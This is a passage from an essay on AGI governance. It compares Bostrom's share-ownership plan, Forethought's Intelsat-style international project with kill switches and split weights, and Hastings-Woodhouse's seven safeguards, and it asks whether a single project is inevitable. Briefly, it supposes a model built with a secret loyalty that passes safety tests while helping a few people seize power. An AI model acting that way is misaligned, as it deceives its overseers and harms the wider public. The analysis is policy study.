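A journalist who writes a newsletter about AI and geopolitics argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the recommendation rested on "threadbare evidence". The commission had heard 59 witnesses that year, but only one of its six hearings was mainly about new technology. The commission can only advise. A year later, the first item in its *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* was about export controls, sanctions and other economic tools. Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) that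 the commission now wanted a sweeping national effort on quantum technology.

The US government's main agreements with AI companies in 2026 kept those companies separate rather than moving them towards a merged project. The Pentagon signed similar contracts with five companies, and six signed the White House accord. An international project looked even less likely after the American delegation in India spoke of rejecting global governance of AI.

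### A shared laboratory or a shared company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) considers an AGI laboratory run jointly by several countries, like CERN. Bostrom thinks it would be fairer than an American project, and that other great powers might find it easier to accept. But it would need enormous public funding and long negotiations, and might not keep up with private companies. It would also have trouble keeping secrets. CERN loses little when a visiting physicist takes an idea home, but an AGI laboratory would have to stop staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, from taking its code and models.

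Dividing up votes would be another problem. CERN gives each member state one vote. If a worldwide AGI project did the same, citizens of about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Giving every person one vote could be worse, because a country with AGI might increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote everyone else. Forethought prefers weighted votes that stay fixed.

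Bostrom points out that a CERN for AI would eliminate its competitors only if every capable country also banned other frontier research on its territory, and he doubts that they are willing to.

His own proposal is closer to the present arrangement. Companies would keep developing AGI, but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He does not say whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the US government could help it by limiting competitors' access to chips and letting it buy them. China could own part of it, perhaps up to 20%, and would then have something to lose by sabotaging it.

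Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly more equal.

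Control could be much less equal than ownership. In his example, each share carries one, ten or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. Founders who held just 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes each, would have about 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design for a single project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The original Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Its member countries invested in it, shared the returns, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

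The AGI version would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join too. The shares would go to:

- the United States (52%);
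- the other eight founders together (15%);
- all countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members (10%);
- other countries, companies and individuals that want to invest (23%), though only countries could vote.

The United States would hold a simple majority of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which lab gets the contract, what values the AI should have, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the aim is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave the rest to the United States, which might then agree to join.

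This could give the other founders a good deal of power, depending on how many shares companies buy and whether those shares, which carry no votes, count toward the total. All nine founders together would have 67% of the shares, barely more than two thirds, so a single dissenter could be enough to block a major decision if no other country voted for it. But if companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. It would then need the consent of five other founders, but no other country's votes. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix does not include the consent requirement.

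Private labs would do the work under contract, with training runs three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Outside the project, members would forbid training above 10²⁷ operations without permission. That threshold looks too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that, so labs could have kept making frontier models without permission. The project could lower the threshold, but it would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

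The founders would also have physical ways to resist an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut any of them down. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them into pieces, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The kill switches would probably matter more once the model was in use, because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it.

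Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might well refuse kill switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and have the right to destroy only its own. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but its chips would keep running if it broke the agreement.

Relying on American promises alone has a bad precedent. Bostrom cites the written agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill on Britain's part in the Manhattan Project as an example of commitments that did not last long. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most of the research its scientists had contributed to.

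Sharing the technology among members could also help it spread. A discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* responds that an AGI project could share less than the original Intelsat, which gave its members all its technical information, and that membership might give countries less reason to build frontier AI themselves.

Forethought published the Intelsat plan mainly in case a sudden change in politics made an international project possible and leaders needed a plan quickly. Its author has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Forethought does not plan to take the work further.

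### Seven safeguards for a government project

The designs so far are mostly about who would own and control the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts from a project that the US government already controls and asks how to make it less dangerous. The report takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. Its seven features are:

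- **Reporting.** Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities at fixed intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list.
- **Pauses.** Even junior staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can. A longer halt would need more senior approval.
- **A board.** Technical experts would approve or forbid new training runs and uses of a model inside the project.
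- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would look for weaknesses in the safety work, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division.** It would track how far China had really got and plan for crises, including an attempted coup by people inside the project.
- **A verification project.** Researchers outside the core project would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty limiting AI.
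- **A plan for automated research.** The board would set limits on how much authority the project could give to AI researchers and how far they could speed up its work.

The board is the most important of these because Congress would give it legal power to block major steps, such as starting a training run or letting a model help with research. Before each step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which the board could approve only by a supermajority. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, two members could block a training run.

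The precedents for such a board are weak. In 1945 the Interim Committee could only advise the president on nuclear energy and on using the bomb against Japan. Its four scientific advisers had even less power, since they were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants today, can require the Energy Department to respond to its recommendations but not to accept them. The closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding safety rules for power stations. But it regulates plants that other organisations run, whereas the AGI board would have to stop the government's own top-priority project.

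### What would stop the project from ignoring them

Forethought raises an objection to any such list by asking what would stop a single project from ignoring its own checks once it had enormous power.

An emergency halt or an internal audit would not stop determined leaders, who could restart the training run or reassign the auditors. Staff might refuse to help, but they could not take their complaint to a rival lab, and the project could increasingly replace them with AI. Reports to outsiders would be harder to suppress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general could audit the project. By law, the Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year. The public can see those reports within 60 days, except for secret material, which might be most of what mattered in an AGI project.

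The board would be better protected, because Congress would have created it and a court could order the project to obey it. But if the board followed the model of the nuclear bodies, the president would nominate its members and also be in charge of the project. A president who disliked the board's decisions could try to replace its members or claim that an emergency overrode those decisions. Congress could make this difficult if it found out in time and wanted to resist.

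A board also needs people who understand frontier models, and many such people would already work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. This would work at first, but if outsiders could no longer train or study frontier models, their knowledge would soon be out of date.

To limit its power, the board would judge technical safety but have no say over strategy. But a model that did exactly what its developers wanted could pass every safety test and still help a few of them seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse's report leaves concentration of power out of scope, though its crisis plans allow for military intervention against a coup, which would work only if the army had not already joined the plotters.

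One advantage of a single project is that it could set a danger threshold and stick to it without worrying about a less careful American lab. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause partly because of its competitors. But the commission's programme would exist to race China, so its leaders could still use competition to justify taking risks.

The conflict would probably come early. Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a strict board would therefore have to delay AGI. Congress seems very unlikely to pay for a race and then let a few experts stop it, at least before a serious accident.

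The founders' kill switches in the Intelsat plan are a stronger check than anything in this list, because foreign governments would hold them and an American president could not dismiss those governments. They are also the part of the plan that the United States is least likely to accept.

### One project trains, several companies sell

Another approach is to give the single project less to do. Forethought suggests it could be limited to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell to the public. The law could also stop the project from making money, lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

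This would keep some experts outside the project. Engineers at the companies would use the project's models every day and would probably notice if new ones stopped arriving or got worse. Their employers would have the money and the motive to complain. If somebody had built a secret loyalty into the original model, it might spread to every company's products, but several independent teams would be looking for faults in the model.

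The companies would still depend on one supplier. The project could keep its best model for itself, or punish a company for criticism by sending it new models last. Forethought acknowledges that a single project would share its models only because of a policy, which is easier to reverse than a competing lab's need for income.

If the design leaves later training to companies, they could still race each other at the stage that might matter most. In Anthropic's older models, reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, made most of the difference. The companies would have much less to compete over if the project did it instead.

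### Is one project inevitable?

Some people think a single project is inevitable, so arguing about whether to have one is pointless and it would be better to start designing a good one now. Forethought agrees that this would follow if a single project were inevitable, but does not think it is.

The simplest reason to expect one project is that rising costs reduce the number of labs, but Forethought thinks revenue could still support more than one. At the end of 2026 there were three leading American labs, despite costs that would have seemed absurd when DeepMind started.

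The risk of a runaway lead is harder to dismiss. If AI rapidly improved itself, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it was effectively a world government. Forethought considers this likely enough to plan for. External oversight and forced sales of near-frontier models might prevent it, but only if governments imposed them before one lab got too far ahead.

The third argument is that AGI will matter too much to national security for any government to leave it to companies. Forethought replies that a government can be heavily involved without merging companies, as it is with defence contractors. Bostrom describes how the United States controls companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing through purchasing, security clearances and on-site inspectors, although private investors own them. But he thinks AGI companies would be easier to nationalise, because they might make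 vast profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for unemployment. Arms manufacturers, by contrast, protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts.

The US government might not need to nationalise the labs. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government could perhaps use it to take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

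Forethought has itself moved partly towards this argument. It now expects that if a private company built AGI first, the government would take charge in a hurry and without its allies. The government could still direct several labs, but in a hurry it might find one lab easier to control.

### Why labs keep splitting

Frontier labs have shown little sign of merging on their own. Their founders do not trust each other enough, as Hassabis's 2015 meeting showed. Researchers can also leave and take their knowledge with them, as Google found in 2026.

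Famous researchers who leave to start their own labs have no difficulty raising money. Sutskever raised billions for a company with no product, and even Google has invested in Anthropic and in Jeff Dean's new company. Backing several labs is a sensible way for investors to avoid missing the winner, but it makes it hard to keep research in one lab, because almost any famous researcher who disagrees with the boss can start another.

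Antitrust law also discourages mergers, but a government that wanted a single project could waive it, as Bostrom suggests. It could also ban frontier training outside that project, leaving investors with no rival lab to fund and scientists who resigned with nowhere to continue their work. So the forces that keep labs apart make a voluntary merger very unlikely, but they would be much less of an obstacle to a determined government.

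The state would then have to keep the ban in place, and Intelsat's history suggests that this might get harder. The Soviet Union helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik. Intelsat also faced competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project might not need to last nearly as long, because its supporters mainly want time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, and even a few months could be valuable. But training methods are improving much faster than satellites did, and every improvement would make it cheaper to break the ban.

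### Could anyone have prevented the race?

Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, which would mean Hassabis's single team never had a real chance. His book also includes the argument that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop American companies from competing with each other, though this may be Hassabis's view rather than Mallaby's.

One reviewer of the book was not convinced. The reviewer argued that rivalry between states does not rule out cooperation, since countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The reviewer also thought Mallaby's own evidence pointed to Altman and Musk as the people who set off the race, for reasons unrelated to China, which would make China mostly an excuse for a competition that people wanted anyway.

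The reviewer seems right about how the race started. Altman's first email to Musk was about Google, and Musk was worried about Hassabis and Page. But this doesn't show that a single team could have succeeded. Hassabis would still have had to persuade Facebook and every ambitious scientist who later wanted to run a lab. China may also be a much better reason not to stop now than in 2015.

Nuclear treaties are also an odd precedent for a single project, because they are much closer to having several labs under a common rule. The United States and the Soviet Union kept separate weapons programmes and agreed on limits. In 1988 their scientists worked together on seismic methods for checking that both sides were complying with a treaty limiting the size of underground tests.
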